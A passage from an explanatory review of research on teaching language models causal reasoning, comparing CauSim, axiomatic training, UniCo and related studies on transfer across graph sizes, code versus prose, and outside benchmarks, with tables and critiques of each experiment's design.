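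After training, the 3B model beat the untrained 7B model from the same family by 17 points on meaningless names but by only 2 on medicine. It also beat Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model from the next generation, on meaningless names but lost to it by 8.5 points on medicine. GPT-5.5, which is no longer a frontier model, led the trained model by less than 6 points on meaningless names and by almost 30 on medicine. These comparisons show that a small model can come close to a much stronger one on the kind of program it trained on and remain far behind on another. They cannot show whether simulator training is an efficient way to reach a given score, because Astorga and colleagues did not match the models for size, earlier training or computing power.

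### Why the training programs have meaningless names

Astorga and colleagues chose meaningless names so that a model could not answer from what it already knew about the subject. One of their medical rules sets infection status to "no_infection" when exposure is "none", to "colonized" when exposure is "low", and to "infected" otherwise. A model could guess that no exposure means no infection without reading the rule. One of the programs with meaningless names sets XQ to "XQ" if its noise variable is "aa" or "bb", and to "xq" otherwise, which a model could not guess.

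*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) measured how much models depend on familiar names. It replaced the meaningful names in questions from three causal benchmarks with placeholders, leaving the causal graph and the probabilities unchanged. For models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 7.6, 27.0 and 11.1 points on the three benchmarks. The correct answers had not changed, so a model that relied only on the stated structure should have scored the same. Lost background knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because placeholders may also be harder to keep apart over a long calculation.

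That result is consistent with most untrained models scoring higher on CauSim's medical programs, but the CauSim comparison is less controlled because GPT-5 wrote the medical programs separately, from a different prompt. The prompt for the meaningless programs suggests if-else conditions, loops and string comparisons, while the prompt for the medical ones calls for rules with a clinical or biological basis. The two sets may therefore differ in the kinds of rules they contain as well as in their names.

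A cleaner test would replace the names in the medical programs with meaningless ones and keep every rule the same. If the trained model then scored higher, the familiar names would have been lowering its score. If it scored about the same, the lost half of the gain would have more to do with the rules. *SynthWorlds* applies this kind of matching to collections of documents, using two versions with the same network of connections, one with real names and the other with invented ones.

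### What stays the same in the medical test

The medical test closely resembles the training apart from its subject matter. GPT-5 wrote both sets of programs using the same step-by-step method. Both use the same three graph shapes, and the questions have the same format.

The prompts also give a lot of help. Astorga and colleagues print several examples, which contain the complete program and a definition of do(X = v). The counterfactual prompt spells out abduction, intervention and prediction in order, and specifies that the observation is evidence only for the first step. A model can answer correctly by following the instructions and tracing the code without a mistake, even if it does not know what a counterfactual is.

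The code in the printed intervention question is easy to trace. The program has five variables, and the prompt gives the values of all five noise variables. The question sets TU to "TUO" and asks for the value of every variable. ZY depends on the other four and is "nul" unless each of them has a particular value. XQ doesn't have the required value, so ZY is "nul" with or without the intervention. A model would therefore answer correctly if it copied the new value of TU and computed the other variables as if there were no intervention.

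Some of the improvement could also come from learning the answer format. In both printed questions with meaningless names, the program returns its variables in lower case, but the answer must list them in capitals. This difference probably caused few errors for the 7B model, which correctly answered almost 90% of questions about one-variable programs before any training. It may have caused more for the 3B model.

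The medical result is therefore good evidence that the training improved more than the handling of particular strings. It is weak evidence about medicine, because the test requires no medical knowledge, and such knowledge helps only when a guess based on it happens to match the rule.

### Larger programs than in training

CauSim's main training runs use only even sizes up to eight variables, so the scores at nine and ten show whether the gains extend to larger systems. In the experiment on who writes the programs, Astorga and colleagues list the 7B model's accuracy at every size. These are the averages over both types of question after training on GPT-5's programs, with 15 questions of each type per program and size:

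| Variables | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| 7 | No | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| 8 | Yes | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 9 | No | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| 10 | No | 3.7 | 8.4 |

The gain at nine and ten variables was about 5 points, the same as at eight, the largest size used in training. But a ten-variable chain is only a longer version of an eight-variable chain.

Astorga and colleagues write that a model may do well by exploiting templates or regularities in the wording, and that their results do not prove it has learned causal mechanisms. They propose testing on families of graphs, rules, noise distributions and interventions that were absent from training, while keeping the surface form of the questions the same. The experiments with if-else programs did a limited version of this by adding loops and extra hidden inputs. Older work tested new graph shapes more systematically,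 but with much simpler questions.

### Training on chains and testing on branching graphs

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) taught models one general rule of causality at a time. The first was transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Each training example stated some causal links, asked a question and gave the answer, as in "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes."

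Transitivity does not hold in every causal system. Suppose x switches a between 1 and 2, and y depends only on whether a is 0. Then x affects a, and a affects y, but x never affects y. The team excluded such cases by assuming stability, which means that whenever one variable has no effect on another, this follows from the graph and not from the particular rules or numbers. The arrows alone therefore determine the answer, which makes the questions much simpler than CauSim's, where a model has to work out what each rule does.

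To make sure that the model had not seen similar questions before, the team trained one from scratch. It had 67 million parameters, less than a fortieth of the size of the 3B models in CauSim, and a vocabulary of only 69 items. The training set had about 175,000 examples with three to six variables, and the variables had random names of one to three characters. The team compared two main kinds of training data:

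- **Forward chains only.** Every arrow points from one variable to the next, as in X → Y → Z.
- **Mixed chains.** Some of the chains have randomly reversed arrows, as in X → Y ← Z.

The next test used graphs that branch and merge, with an average of 1.4 arrows per variable, whereas a chain always has fewer than one. The same team repeated the experiment with d-separation, the test for whether every path between two variables is blocked. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50.

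| Rule | Model | 5 variables | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Small model, forward chains only | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 |
| | Small model, mixed chains | 88 | 79 | 72 | 68 |
| | GPT-4, untrained | 95 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| d-separation | Small model, mixed chains | 70 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| | Llama 8B, untrained | 47 | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| | Llama 8B, trained on mixed chains | 80 | 74 | 72 | 67 |
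| | GPT-4, untrained | 53 | 54 | 62 | 52 |

On transitivity, the small model could apply some of what it learned from chains to branching graphs, even at twice the largest training size. But its accuracy dropped steadily as the graphs grew, and GPT-4 was more accurate at every size.

The variety of the training data made a large difference. In a forward chain whose arrows appear in order, X causes Z exactly when the text mentions X first. A model trained only on such chains can answer every training question from the order of the names, and this shortcut also works on longer forward chains. It fails on "X causes Y. Z causes Y.", where X comes first but does not cause Z. Consistent with this, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues found that the model trained on forward chains handled longer ones, but not branching graphs or reversed arrows. On a test that combined shuffled sentences, reversed arrows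 and chains of nine variables, it scored 61%, compared with 76% for the model trained on mixed chains.

The positional encoding, which represents where each word stands in the text, also affected the scores. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs such an encoding or some other way to pick up word order. The small models in the table use rotary encoding, which represents the distance between words. With sinusoidal encoding, an older method, the model trained on mixed chains scored 52% instead of 68% on transitivity with 12 variables. A failure on larger graphs can therefore come from how the network handles longer text rather than from what it has learned about causes.

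The test on completely reversed chains, where the researchers report 94% accuracy at six variables, is less demanding than it sounds. They describe this structure as absent from the training data, but one of their two mixed training sets contained about 12,000 such chains, produced accidentally by the random reversals. The other set used fewer reversals but would have contained some as well. The branching graphs are better evidence because no chain can have that shape.

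On d-separation, the small model clearly beat GPT-4 at five variables but was close to guessing by 12. GPT-4 was close to guessing at most sizes. A 2024 workshop summary of the project, *Teaching causal reasoning to language models*, says that models with fewer than 100 million parameters can surpass GPT-4. That is true for d-separation on the smaller graphs, but not for transitivity on branching ones. The trained Llama model generalized much better than the small one, scoring 67% at 12 variables. The Llama model was also over a hundred times larger and had already learned from ordinary text, and either advantage could explain the difference.

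### Learning a causal world from examples

In all these tests, the prompt contains the causal system, as code in CauSim and as a list of arrows in axiomatic training. In *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026), models instead learn the system during training.

The researchers generate a causal world with a known graph and Boolean rules, turn observations from it into text, and fine-tune language models on that text. The models then answer simple prediction questions, association questions and intervention questions about the world. The researchers can change the composition of the training text and see which abilities appear.

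The models learned individual rules, and they could handle situations that were rare or absent in the original mixture if the training text included some examples of them. But they struggled to combine rules into causal chains they had not seen, to deal with new scenario structures, and to use what they had learned from one task on a related one. The researchers conclude that the models had learned local pieces of causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole world.

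Suppose some training texts show that opening a valve fills a tank, and others show that a full tank sets off an alarm, but none mentions the valve and the alarm together. A model may answer questions about each link correctly, but to work out that opening the valve sets off the alarm, it has to retrieve both rules from its parameters and combine them. In CauSim, the two rules would be next to each other in the prompt.

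This difference may also explain why results on related tasks conflict. Lu and colleagues found that practice on association questions greatly improved a model's answers to intervention questions. Their prompts described the whole system each time, so the model could reuse a method of calculation. A model that has to remember the system needs its knowledge in a form that works for both kinds of question, and learning to predict what usually happens together may not produce that form.

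### Applying rules and acquiring them

One line of research thus measures whether a model can apply a stated rule, and the other measures whether it can learn a rule from examples and then use it. The small program from the first section, y = floor(u / x), can test both abilities. To test the first, a researcher shows the model the rule and asks what y would have been if x had been different. To test the second, the researcher trains the model on many sentences such as "u was 3, x was 2 and y was 1", then asks the same question without showing the rule. To answer, the model must have learned from those sentences that y is u divided by x, rounded down.

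Both abilities have practical uses. If a doctor pastes a treatment guideline into a prompt and asks what would follow from a change in dose, the model has to apply the rules it is given. Without the guideline, the doctor depends on what the model learned from its training text. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) was designed with this second use in mind. It fine-tuned models on invented descriptions of when and where events happened and of what would have happened otherwise, then asked which events caused which. The researchers considered this closer to training a model on a large collection of medical journals than putting the descriptions in a prompt would be.

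CauSim's medical scores measure only how well models apply rules. Astorga and colleagues' comparison of five SCM-based approaches lists how each one gives the model the rules. The two approaches that train models both describe the rules. Only one approach gives examples instead, and it tests models without training them.

Many real questions require a model to combine facts stated in the prompt with knowledge from its training. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) studied this combination, mainly with GPT-4o, now an old model. The prompts supported that knowledge, added to it, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the prompt and sometimes followed it too closely, neglecting relevant knowledge. Simple fine-tuning helped only slightly with counterfactual questions and sometimes made factual answers worse.

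Some evidence suggests that training can improve the combining step. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions that require several facts, such as questions about invented family trees. The models improved on all five multi-fact tests built from real-world material. The invented facts could not supply the answers to those tests, so the researchers attribute the gain to the models becoming better at combining facts. Training on real questions still worked better. The tasks were not causal, but the result suggests that the failures in the synthetic-worlds study may depend partly on how its models were trained. Those models learned from descriptions of a world, whereas the models in this study were rewarded for answers that required several facts.

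The results also contrast less sharply with CauSim's than the summaries of the two projects suggest. Astorga and colleagues report an improvement over an untrained model, but their trained 3B model still gets more than two thirds of the medical questions wrong. The synthetic-worlds project tests whether a model can generalize reliably, which is a higher standard. The training methods also differ, since CauSim's models learn from their own correct solutions rather than from descriptions of events.

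A direct comparison would train two models on the same simulators. One would have the rules in every prompt, while the other would see only examples of each system's behavior during training. Both would then answer the same questions about new combinations of variables. If only the second model failed, the difficulty would be in learning and recalling the rules. If both failed, at least part of the difficulty would be in combining them.

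## Tests across code, symbols and ordinary language

Treatment guidelines are written in prose, but the medical test in the previous section gave models the rules as Python code. CauSim and UniCo tested whether training on one form of description helps with another, and their results seem to conflict. In CauSim, training on code improved answers about prose more than training on prose did. In UniCo, training on one form mostly helped with that same form.

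### One rule in code and in prose

Here is a rule in the style of CauSim's medical programs:

```
def f_illness(exposure, u_immunity):
    if exposure == "none":
        return "well"
    if u_immunity == "strong":
        return "mild"
    return "severe"
```

CauSim's prose version would read roughly like this:

> illness is the output of f_illness. Its inputs are exposure and u_immunity. If exposure equals "none", return "well"; otherwise, if u_immunity equals "strong", return "mild"; otherwise return "severe".

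The author of a patient leaflet might write instead:

> The illness is mild in people with strong immunity and severe in everybody else, though nobody falls ill without meeting the virus.

Suppose a patient was not exposed and stayed well, and we want to know what would have happened with exposure. The observation doesn't tell us about the patient's immunity, so the illness could have been mild or severe. This reasoning is the same for all three descriptions, but each takes different work to interpret. The code lists the inputs, and its layout shows which condition applies first. CauSim's prose lacks that layout, so a reader has to keep track of each "otherwise". A reader of the leaflet must also work out what the variables are, recognize "meeting the virus" as exposure, and notice that the last clause overrides the rest of the sentence.

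CauSim's prose is often close to a transcription of the code because the prompt requires it to be complete. The language model that writes the prose must also name the inputs in their original order and give each variable its own paragraph, with causes before effects. It may not use code, equations or lists, but the result still contains function names, quoted values and the word "return".

In one medical description that Astorga and colleagues print, a patient's vaccination history is called "uv" in one place and "U_vaccination_history" in another, so the reader still has to match the two. The last rule in that description adds up points. Community exposure, partial vaccination and typical immunity score one point each, and an ordinary strain of the infection adds none. The total of 3 means a moderate infection. Full vaccination would have removed one point and made the infection mild.

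### Medical systems described in prose

Astorga and colleagues compared three trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B on medical systems described in prose. They trained one on code with meaningless names, one on prose descriptions of systems with meaningless names, and one on the code and then the prose. None of this training used medical material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over systems with one to ten variables and calculated from the paper's scores for each size.

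| Training | Intervention | Counterfactual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| Prose | 18.3 | 20.5 | 19.4 |
| Code | 28.5 | 33.3 | 30.9 |
| Code, then prose | 30.9 | 37.9 | 34.4 |

Training on code raised accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 7 for training on prose, and the code-trained model beat the prose-trained one at every size. The code-trained model did as well on medical prose as on medical code, although it had scored about 6 points lower on the prose before training.

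The paper describes 300 questions of each type at each size, but the test may have used only 100, since every score is a whole percentage. Rounding could also explain this. With 100, each model would have answered 2,000 questions in total, and the 11.5-point lead of code over prose would still be very unlikely to come from chance. The 3.5-point lead of the combined training is less certain, especially because many of the questions concern smaller and larger versions of the same systems.

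The combined model also received twice as many training questions, with a full set in code and another in prose. Accuracy on code had kept rising as the team added code questions, so a second set of those might also have helped. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the extra gain came from the prose. The average rose only for larger systems, from 23.0% to 30.4% with five to ten variables. With one to four, it fell from 42.8% to 40.4%.

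The scores on one-variable systems are surprisingly low. An intervention in such a system can only set that one variable, so the question contains the answer. The code-trained model got 54% of these questions right in prose, and the combined model 52%. The untrained 7B model had scored about 90% on one-variable interventions in code. Some of the errors on prose must come from something other than a failure to trace causes, perhaps confusion over names or the required answer format.

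### The advantage of code depends on the graph

Medical prose differs from the training code in both subject matter and form. Astorga and colleagues also tested the models on prose with meaningless names. This prose differs from the code-trained model's training data only in form, and it matches the prose-trained model's training data in both form and subject matter.

The paper reports separate results for the "inverted star", the graph shape in which many causes lead to one effect. The last column below is an estimate of the average result for the other two shapes, chains and layered graphs. It assumes that all three shapes contributed equally to the overall average.

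| Training | All shapes | Inverted stars | Chains and layered graphs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 17.6 | 13 |
| Prose | 25.5 | 33.9 | 21 |
| Code | 27.9 | 47.0 | 18 |
| Code, then prose | 34.2 | 61.6 | 21 |

Overall, training on code worked slightly better than training on prose, even when the test was in prose, but the whole advantage came from inverted stars. On the other shapes, training on prose was probably a little better, and training on code before prose was no better than training on prose alone.

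In an inverted star, every variable except the final effect depends only on its own noise variable. A model can work out most of the values separately, so one mistake does not spread through the system as it would in a chain. Code training may have taught the model to look up many simple rules reliably, which would help most in this shape. However, the sets of systems must differ in more than shape, because the prose-trained model scored 100% on the inverted-star set and about 67% on the others even when the systems had only one variable and therefore no shape.

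This matters for the medical result too. The medical test has 100 questions of each type at each size, which is the number a single graph shape would supply (20 systems with five questions each). The complete medical description in the paper is an inverted star. If the medical test consisted mainly of inverted stars, code's large lead there would be little evidence about other kinds of system. Separate medical scores for each shape would settle this.

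Code training also raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on prose with meaningless names from 11.4% to 37.0%, a gain about 85% as large as its gain on code. Qwen's gain on prose was 13.3 points, about 54% of its gain on code. Qwen had trained on many more code questions, which may have made its skills more specific to code, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

Llama kept more of its gain when the form changed than when the subject matter changed, as only 57% carried over to medical code. This would be expected if the prose stays close to the program, and it does not show that Llama could handle the patient leaflet.

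### One system in symbols, code and a story

UniCo's prose is much further from code. Dai and colleagues print one system in all three forms. In the story version, a dispute between the Church and the Argentine government may escalate, a bishop may repeat his controversial remarks, the government may remove him from a post, and the public may come to see a threat to religious freedom. One rule and one question look like this:

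| Form | Chance that the government removes the bishop | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A table of P(X0 = 1) for each combination of X1 and X3 | What is the conditional average treatment effect of X1 on X2, given X0 = 1? |
| Code | A list called var_2, with positions chosen by var_14 and var_15 | Run the function many times with input 1 and with input 0, and discard runs that return None. How do the rates of returning 1 differ? |
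| Prose | Sentences about what the government does in calm and heated disputes | Among cases where the government removes him, how much does forcing him to repeat his remarks change the chance that the public sees a threat? |

The calculation is the same each time. The dispute escalates with probability 0.9. If the bishop has to repeat his remarks, the government removes him with probability 0.3 in an escalated dispute and 0.8 in a contained one. After a removal, the public sees a threat with probability 0.9 if the dispute escalated and 0.1 if it did not. Among the cases with a removal, the chance that the public sees a threat is

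(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.72

If he has to stay quiet, the government removes him with probability 0.4 in either kind of dispute, and the same calculation gives a chance of 0.82. Forcing him to speak lowers that chance by about 10 percentage points because it changes which disputes end in his removal.

A different part of this problem is harder to see in each form. The symbolic question names the quantity to calculate. The code implements the intervention without naming it, by overwriting a variable with the function's input, and returns None to remove cases that do not meet the condition. The story keeps words such as "forced" but spreads the probabilities over several paragraphs. UniCo's prompt requires a story without bullet points or symbolic names. The language model must also write it so that readers cannot spot the relationships at first glance,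 which is almost the opposite of the aim of CauSim's prompt.

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 35.4% of questions correctly in symbols, 16.1% in code and 19.8% in prose. Dai and colleagues describe this as a large drop when the same kind of question is rephrased. But the symbolic test also includes 1,500 questions about the arrows alone, which require a judgment rather than a calculated probability and have no version in code or prose. The model got about 55% of these right. Without them, it scored about 28% in symbols, which is about 12 points higher than in code and 8 points higher than in prose.

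The remaining gap may come as much from trouble recognizing which type of question is being asked as from trouble reading the rules. UniCo's code questions leave out the task's name, and omitting it sharply lowered the SFT model's score in CauGym. Adding the name to the code and prose versions would show how much of the gap comes from its absence.

Code was the hardest form in UniCo. In CauSim, however, the untrained 3B model scored about 15% on both code and prose when the names were meaningless. Whether code makes a causal question easier depends on what the program shows. CauSim's programs have one function for each variable, and the prompt explains what an intervention is. UniCo's programs often use names such as var_14, and the model has to infer both the causal structure and the kind of question.

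### Training on one form or all three

To test how the mix of forms affects training, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several sets of 5,000 examples. Some sets contained only one form, some contained only one level of the causal ladder, and one was mixed. Training on a single form raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form and 7.6 points on the other two.

The mixed set worked best, with an average gain of 23.7 points across forms and levels. The specialized sets produced an average gain of only 19.2 points, even when the test matched their own form or level. The mixed set divided its 5,000 examples among all the forms and levels, so variety seems to have helped more than extra practice on one kind of question.

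The gap between 20.4 and 7.6 probably makes transfer look weaker than it is. Questions about arrows alone exist only in symbols, so only a model trained on symbols can improve through practice on them. The averages also combine six kinds of transfer, from each form to the other two, so an average could be low even if transfer from code to prose is good.

### Why the two projects seem to disagree

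The two teams disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Astorga and colleagues test which training works best for a test in prose, while Dai and colleagues measure how much a model's gain shrinks when the form changes. By the second measure, the projects' results are fairly close. About 54% of Qwen's gain in CauSim carried over from code to prose, and about 37% carried over between forms in UniCo. In both projects, training on more than one form produced the highest average scores.

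UniCo's results still give no reason to expect code training to beat prose training on prose. It may have done so in CauSim because the models learned only from solutions that passed the answer check. If the model solved more questions in code, it would have had more solutions to learn from. The untrained model did equally well in both forms, so it probably started with similar numbers of correct solutions in each. But a gap could have grown later, because the curriculum samples new solutions after each program size. The same process may have helped the combined model, which began its prose training with a success rate of about 28% instead of 15%. The team doesn't report how many solutions it kept in each form.

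The kind of rule may also affect transfer. Most of CauSim's rules require finding the right condition and copying a value, which can work much the same way in code and in a close transcription. Most UniCo questions require setting up a probability calculation and doing the arithmetic. Arithmetic does not rule out transfer, though, since RLVR on code also improved answers to arithmetic word problems in the experiments with if-else programs.

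SFT on a stronger model's solutions did not have that effect, so the training method is another plausible cause. UniCo's models learned from other models' solutions, while CauSim's learned from their own. The if-else experiments are the only direct evidence here that the training method affects transfer from code to prose. They compared training on a teacher's solutions with RLVR, not with training on a model's own accepted solutions. Dai and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning.

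The difference between prose and code is an obvious possible explanation, but neither project tested it in isolation. A study of a different kind of training shows that even very simple sentences can be an obstacle. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) added a loop that lets a model repeat internal computations before it answers. The model was trained on rows of symbols, then tested on the same computation in template sentences such as "Ben hands the token to Max." Very little of the skill carried over until the model was trained on sentences. CauSim's models write out their reasoning, which may let them translate an unfamiliar description into familiar steps. The loop can't do this because it works internally.

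There is also some evidence that code is a good foundation. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the language in which a model writes its solutions to logic problems. Gains were largest in the language used for training, but training on Python solutions also helped with ordinary text and two specialized formal languages. They suggest that this may be because models see so much code in their earlier training. Not every formal language is a good foundation, since training on one of the specialized languages, which describes problems as lists of constraints, lowered accuracy in Python by 15.8 points. The study also varies the form of the solution, whereas CauSim and UniCo vary the form of the question.

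### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would reuse CauSim's trained models. Researchers could rewrite the same medical systems as stories, following UniCo's instructions, and ask the models the same questions. If the code-trained model lost its lead over the prose-trained one, code training would seem to help only with prose that resembles code. If both models lost accuracy but the code-trained model kept its lead, the prose's resemblance to code could not explain that lead.

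Testing the effect of accepted solutions would require new training. The team could use the same number of solutions from each form at every program size, all drawn from the same systems. If code led under those conditions, the lead would have to come from what the model learned from the solutions. Giving the code-only model a second set of code questions would also make the comparison with combined training fair.

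To test whether the difference between the projects comes mainly from the kind of rule or the training method, researchers could write both logical rules and probability tables in all three of UniCo's forms. They would then train separate models on each form, using a teacher's solutions, the model's own solutions or RLVR. If logical rules transferred well under every method, the kind of rule would explain most of the difference. If only models that learned from their own attempts transferred well, the training method would explain most of it.

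Such a study should also test prose-trained models on code, a result that CauSim's comparison does not include. If training on prose helped with code as much as training on code helps with prose, code would be no better a foundation than prose.

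## Tests on benchmarks built by other researchers

When one team writes both the training questions and the test, both can contain the same mistake. For example, if the answer key reversed the sign of some effects, a model could score well by learning the reversal. New questions from the same generator would repeat the error, so they could not expose it. They would also have the same wording, answer format and range of rules as the training questions. A benchmark from another team usually shares fewer of these features, so a gain there is less likely to come from habits learned from one generator.

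Some of these tests are more independent than others, however. CauSim's outside tests use other researchers' causal systems but keep CauSim's own question format. UniCo's outside tests use other researchers' questions as well, although some of those questions resemble UniCo's training data.

### Published networks in CauSim's format

Astorga and colleagues tested their best 3B model, trained only on code with meaningless names, on the Asia, Cancer and Survey networks. These are Bayesian networks, which consist of a graph and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Asia is about lung disease, Cancer about smoking and pollution, and Survey about how people travel. All three are small illustrative examples, although the paper calls them real-world causal graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt, before and after training.

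| Network | Intervention | Counterfactual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 2 → 12 | 6 → 19 | 4.0 → 15.5 |
| Cancer | 6 → 8 | 7 → 15 | 6.5 → 11.5 |
| Survey | 0 → 3 | 2 → 8 | 1.0 → 5.5 |

Across the three networks, the number of correct answers rose from 23 to 65 out of 600. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the increase on Cancer alone, from 13 to 23 out of 200, could be. The 600 questions also cover only three programs, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a fourth.

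Absolute accuracy stayed low. The Cancer network has five variables with two values each, so after an intervention on one of them, a model guessing the other four at random would get them all right about 6% of the time. The untrained model also scored about 6%, and the trained model scored 8%. When both models got several attempts at each question, their scores were nearly equal on all three networks.

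The conversion also had to specify how the noise works, because the networks' probabilities do not determine it. In the Cancer network, a smoker's chance of cancer is 3% with low pollution and 5% with high pollution. The converted program gives each person a single noise value, so a smoker who has cancer with low pollution would certainly have had it with high pollution. If the program used separate noise for each level of pollution, that smoker's chance of cancer with high pollution would be only 5%. The answer key is still correct for the program, but the counterfactual part of the test comes from CauSim's conversion.

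### School arithmetic as code and as prose

The other outside material in CauSim is GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. From a language model's Python solutions to these problems, Xu and colleagues kept those that gave the right answer and whose starting values matched the numbers in the problem. Astorga and colleagues then converted such programs into SCMs by giving every starting value a noise variable, which could take the original value or others.

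This test includes two types of question that were not in the training. In deduction, the model works out the variables' values from the known noise, and in abduction it works out the noise from the known values.

| Question type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 39.3 | 44.8 |
| Abduction | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Intervention | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Counterfactual | 23.1 | 36.4 |
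| All questions | 33.1 | 39.6 |

Overall accuracy rose from 33.1% to 39.6%, but the gain varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose by 13 points on counterfactual questions but by less than 2 on intervention questions, or about five questions out of 270. In the team's comparison of program generators, the same untrained model scored 25.4% on the counterfactual questions, about 2 points different from its score here, so a difference of that size can arise between runs.

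The trained model answered 45% of deduction questions correctly but only 16% of intervention questions. This is surprising because an intervention question requires the same forward calculation as deduction, with one value overridden, and half of the model's training questions were interventions. As on CauSim's own test, some of the gain on counterfactuals may come from copying observed values.

Astorga and colleagues also wrote a version of these problems in prose that leaves some details unspecified. Of CauSim's outside tests, this 500-question set is the least like the training programs. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 19.4% overall, from 12.2% to 18.9% on counterfactuals, and from 15.3% to 19.8% on interventions. The overall gain is 28 questions, which is probably not due to chance.

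The one example they print is easier than it looks. A café owner records one sandwich on Saturday and two on Sunday. Each sandwich uses two or three pieces of bread, and the recorded number is three. The question sets the total number of pieces to nine and asks how many each sandwich used. The answer is three, because changing the total does not alter its causes. But the total was already nine, so the intervention changes nothing. A model could also get the right answer by copying the three from the record or dividing nine by three. Setting the total to six would have been a better test, since the causal answer would still be three but division would give two.

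### UniCo on seven outside benchmarks

Dai and colleagues ran a broader test without converting the questions. They fine-tuned three models on all 66,603 UniCo examples and tested them on new UniCo questions and on seven other benchmarks. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Model | UniCo's own test | Seven outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 → 51.2 | 58.4 → 68.1 |
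| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 → 53.0 | 59.6 → 68.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 24.4 → 38.2 | 56.8 → 62.0 |

The gains on the outside benchmarks are a little over a third as large as the gains on UniCo's own test. This ratio is only a rough guide to transfer, because the outside scores started much higher and some of them are F1 scores.

Four of the benchmarks have come up before: CaLM, CLadder, Corr2Cause and the if-else programs from *Executable Counterfactuals*. The other three are CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions; the causal questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a general reasoning test; and Com², a test of commonsense reasoning. The table lists all seven roughly from most to least similar to UniCo's training data and shows each model's change in points.

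| Benchmark | What it asks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | Effects of interventions and counterfactual changes, often with stated probabilities | +11.0 | +13.5 | +4.6 |
| CLadder | Yes-or-no questions with a stated graph and probabilities | +7.8 | +6.1 | +3.1 |
| If-else programs | What a program would have returned for a different input | +17.4 | +20.3 | +12.9 |
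| CounterBench | Whether one made-up event would have occurred without another | +5.6 | +4.1 | +1.3 |
| Corr2Cause | Which causal claims follow from a list of correlations | +15.4 | +9.5 | +13.0 |
| BBEH | What caused an everyday event, and which conditions were necessary or sufficient | +9.2 | +7.5 | +2.2 |
| Com² | What-if questions and decisions in everyday situations | +1.7 | +2.8 | −0.9 |

UniCo's gains were smallest on Com², where Olmo's score fell slightly. There was little room to improve, since the untrained models already scored 73 to 78 and two models with 32 billion parameters scored about 80. Olmo also gained little on CounterBench and BBEH. There were only 200 BBEH questions, so Olmo's gain of 2.2 points there amounts to about four more correct answers.

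The if-else programs produced the largest gain for both Qwen models and nearly the largest for Olmo. They are the least independent of the seven tests, because three of UniCo's six authors helped create them. Like UniCo's own data, they use Python code and require the model to infer hidden inputs. Without this benchmark, the average gains would be about 8, 7 and 4 points.

CaLM and CLadder share many question types with UniCo, including treatment effects and natural direct and indirect effects. Gains on them show that the training carries over to another team's wording and numbers, but are weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of problem. CLadder is also a doubtful measure because Clarke and colleagues found that deleting large parts of its questions, including text essential to the causal reasoning, barely changed the scores of many commercial models. A few extra points on CLadder could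 therefore come from better use of its surface patterns.

The Corr2Cause result is more convincing. UniCo's questions state the graph, whereas Corr2Cause requires a model to work backward from correlations to the graphs that could have produced them. The task is partly familiar, because UniCo's independence questions teach the rules that connect graphs to correlations. But the trained Qwen3-4B scored 47.7, compared with 34.5 for Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters.

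### Two rival training sets

Dai and colleagues also trained the same models on CauGym and on CDCR, a dataset adapted from CLadder questions and used to train models to construct the causal graph explicitly. The last column shows in how many of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark training lowered the score.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
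| None | 58.4 | 59.6 | 56.8 | |
| CDCR | 53.6 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 13 |
| CauGym | 60.2 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 7 |
| UniCo | 68.1 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 1 |

Training on CDCR gave every model its highest CLadder score, about 82%, but lowered scores on the if-else programs by 27, 24 and 9 points. CLadder is close to the CDCR training data, and anyone who had looked only at CLadder would have been misled into picking CDCR as the best training set.

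Training on UniCo did not always produce the best score. On CounterBench, Olmo scored 77.1% after training on CDCR and 59.5% after training on UniCo. The 8.1-point lead that Dai and colleagues report averages over both alternatives, and UniCo's average lead over the better alternative for each model is 5.6 points.

The comparison may be unfair to the smaller datasets, because the team repeated them more often to give each model the same number of updates. UniCo's models were trained on each example twice. CauGym has at most 7,000 examples, so its models must have been trained on each one about 19 times or more, and CDCR's at least five times. That much repetition could make a model worse at tasks unlike its training examples. CauGym's generator can produce more questions, so a fairer test of the UniCo and CauGym generators would use 66,603 different examples from each.

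### Teachers and switched-off thinking

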